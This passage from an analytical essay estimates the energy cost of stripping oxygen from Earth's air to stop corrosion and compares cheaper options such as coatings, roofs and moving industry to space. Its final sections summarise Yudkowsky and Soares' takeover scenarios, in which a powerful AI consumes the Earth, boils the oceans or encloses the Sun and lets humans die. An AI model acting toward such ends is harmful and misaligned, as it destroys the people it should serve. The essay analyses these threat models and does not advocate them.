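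Removing oxygen would bring very little benefit until nearly all of it was gone. Removing the first 90 percent uses slightly over half the energy needed to remove 99 percent. By the earlier estimate for a film of water, the remaining 10 percent could still dissolve about 200 µm of constantly wet steel a year, several times what steel in a typical town loses now. Halfway through a hundred-year project, wet steel might therefore be rusting almost as fast as at the start, though oils and plastics would already be lasting longer.

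An owner who gives up at that point has spent $23 quadrillion on electricity, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the air still rusts steel. The model omits this risk, but anyone deciding whether to begin would have to account for it.

### An industry that covers the planet

Removing the oxygen makes the most sense for self-replicating machines on a very large scale. The idea that such machines could spread over the land and then change the air is decades old. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1995 proposal by Lackner and Wendt for a colony of robots, 10 to 30 centimeters long, that would turn desert soil, sunlight and air into more robots and solar panels. The colony would double every three to six months. Once large enough, it could make fresh water or control atmospheric greenhouse gases.

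Lackner and Wendt's robots might benefit from air without oxygen. Their ovens would use hydrogen at around 1,800 °C, which could explode if it leaked into air containing oxygen.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates how quickly such an industry could build its own power supply. With solar panels on all the land, it would have about 6,000 trillion watts, compared with the 18 trillion watts the world uses now. Separating out 99 percent of the oxygen would take all of that power for 17 years, or a sixth of it for a century.

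Corrosion would also have to be a real burden on this industry. If replacing corroded goods still takes the 3.4 percent of energy that Battelle found for the 1970s, and the atmosphere causes 72 percent of that, ending atmospheric corrosion would save 2.4 percent of the energy. At that rate, it would take about 700 years to save as much energy as the removal used. Grinding basalt to absorb the oxygen would take 63 years of energy output, which would take about 2,600 years to recover.

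Those long times might not matter to an owner who expects to run the planet for a million years and values a saving in the distant future as much as one today. As the interest rate approaches zero, the break-even scale shrinks to *U/s*, which doesn't depend on the initial cost. If that owner also places no value on life, removal is worthwhile as long as its upkeep and side effects cost less than the local protection it replaces.

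I think this argument is sound as far as it goes. It fails because the same assumptions make the alternatives better too.

#### Machines that only have to last a year

An industry that can replace its equipment quickly has less reason to make it durable. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast episode with Binder, discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes a design with solar panels made of plastic film about a tenth of a millimeter thick, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. Every component has to last only one year, and a bare steel tower can survive that long without paint.

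The panels contain materials that water would ruin, but a one-micrometer layer of aluminum oxide on each face keeps it out. Making both layers takes 1.2 megajoules per square meter, which the panel generates in about eight hours. Removing the oxygen from the atmosphere would take as much energy as coating enough panels to cover all the world's land, once a year, for about 18,000 years. The panels would still need the layers afterward to keep out water.

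The design also relies on oxygen. It stores power for the night in batteries whose iron rusts as they discharge and turns back into metal as they charge. By my estimate, batteries storing 12 hours of output from 6 petawatts would take about 20 billion tonnes of oxygen from the air every night and return it the next day. The article says that sealed batteries such as lithium-ion ones need around ten times as much material for the same storage. If they also took ten times the energy to make, switching to them would take over 30 times as much energy as the industry would save by dropping the moisture barriers. The owner could instead keep iron-air batteries in closed systems, but storing their oxygen would require a great many tanks.

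#### The same energy could go elsewhere

The energy needed to remove 99 percent of the oxygen could, in theory, lift about 50 trillion tonnes out of Earth's gravity. At 2 percent efficiency, it would lift a trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of all the buildings, roads and machines that exist today. Machines in space would have no oxygen or water vapor around them and far more room to grow. Forethought estimates that solar power in space could capture a billion times as much energy as is possible on Earth.

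A self-replicating industry wouldn't need to launch nearly that much. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites a NASA design from the early 1980s for a lunar factory that would start with 100 tons of equipment and copy itself in a year. If the total kept doubling each year, it would pass 100 billion tons in 30 years. Nobody has built such a factory, but if we assume self-replicating factories on Earth, we have little reason to rule them out on the Moon.

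#### Putting a roof over the land

Most machines stand in the bottom few meters of the atmosphere. The lowest 10 meters of air over all the world's land make up only about one part in 3,000 of the atmosphere. An industry that has covered the land with solar panels could mount them as a roof and treat only the air underneath.

Making enough of the thin plastic panel to cover the land takes about as much energy as the world now uses in a year. A real roof also needs posts, beams and tight joints. Even if the whole roof took a hundred times as much energy as the panel alone, it would take only about a fiftieth of the energy needed to remove the oxygen.

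Drying the air would take little electricity. If the space lost 5 percent of its air a day, as the gas-tight factory described earlier would, dehumidifiers would use about 0.2 percent of what the panels generate. Nearly all the electricity that machines use turns into heat, so the air under the roof would also be warmer and have a lower relative humidity than the air outside.

Filling the whole space with nitrogen would take much more energy, around 5 percent of the panels' output, assuming large plants that use 0.1 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter. Ignoring interest, removing the oxygen from the entire atmosphere would take less energy in total after about three centuries, or twelve if the owner has to grind basalt to absorb the oxygen. Changing the whole atmosphere would therefore eventually make sense for an industry that covers all the land, needs an inert atmosphere around everything it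 owns, ignores interest and stays on Earth for centuries. Such an industry would be unusual, since most machines work well enough in dry air.

### Several owners share one atmosphere

The model so far has a single owner who pays for everything and receives all the savings. If ten equal owners share the machinery, each gets a tenth of the benefit. The whole industry would then have to be ten times as large before removal saved an owner acting alone more than it cost. Each owner would also prefer to let the others pay, since the changed air is a public good. A sealed hall avoids these problems because it protects only the machines inside it.

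Competition also discourages owners from going first. Binder argues that companies and countries with automated industries would reinvest most of their output to keep up with each other, partly because military power depends on production. Suppose an owner in an economy that doubles every year spends a sixth of its output on removing oxygen while a rival reinvests everything. After ten years, the first owner would have only about a third as much machinery as the rival, and the air would hardly have changed.

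The owners might sign a treaty. But they would disagree about how much to remove and who should pay, because they wouldn't benefit equally:

- Owners with machines in deserts, sealed halls or orbit would gain almost nothing.
- Owners of furnaces, gearboxes and long-lived plastics would gain the most from losing the oxygen, but the worst of this damage happens in places that are easy to enclose.
- Owners of iron-air batteries, gas turbines, rockets or fuel would want the oxygen to stay.

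The owners who want oxygen would also be in a strong bargaining position. If the others stored it in tanks, releasing a little would undo much of their work. Locking the oxygen in basalt would prevent that, but it would take several times as much energy. Paying the owners who want oxygen to agree would add to the cost of removal, and they could ask for nearly as much as everyone else expected to gain.

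A single owner would avoid these conflicts, as would a group of AIs that could make and enforce agreements. For either, protecting machines locally would still cost less than changing the whole atmosphere.

### Losing the Earth for other reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the danger of human extinction from AI, expect a powerful AI to consume the Earth for resources whatever corrosion protection costs. The AI would do this in pursuit of some other goal, and people would die in the process. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this the most likely outcome of rushing to build AI smarter than humans.

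Their companion page *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* describes what the AI might want from the Earth. It could boil off the oceans to cool its computers, or turn the planet's matter into probes and send them to other stars. If it waited until it could do these things elsewhere, more distant galaxies would move out of its reach. Later it might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving little sunlight for plants.

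None of this involves removing oxygen to protect metal, and boiling the oceans would leave the air with far more water vapor than it has ever held in human history. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI might burn living things for energy, and estimates from memory that a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. Burning them takes oxygen, so an AI that planned to do this would want to keep the oxygen at least until it had finished.

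A Dyson sphere could remove both gases at no extra cost. If it blocked all the sunlight and its waste heat missed the Earth, the planet would eventually cool to about −240 °C, warmed only by heat from its interior. The water vapor would freeze out first, followed by the oxygen and nitrogen. But according to the companion page, the collectors' infrared radiation could instead overheat the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

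Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not leave the Earth alone just because space has abundant resources, since sparing it would still mean giving some up. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose about one part in 2 billion of the solar energy the AI could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but has no reason to pay.

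The same reasoning counts against removing the oxygen. An AI that wouldn't give up one part in 2 billion of its income to keep people alive wouldn't spend years of a planet's energy removing oxygen if a coating or a roof would prevent rust with less. For both outcomes in Tegmark's example to happen, the AI would have to let everyone die to save a tiny share of its resources, then waste an enormous amount on rust protection.

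One commenter disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion in a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessing that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The commenter puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 percent, and agrees that developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by only about a month. The disagreement is about whether an AI would care enough to accept that delay, which doesn't depend on the cost of corrosion.

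A growing industry could make the planet uninhabitable through waste heat alone. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if a civilization's energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, its planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. At that rate, energy use rises 1,000-fold in about 700 years. If the energy came from nuclear plants, waste heat would by then equal about 15 percent of the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun. An industry could therefore make the planet too hot for people before it was large enough to gain anything by removing the oxygen.
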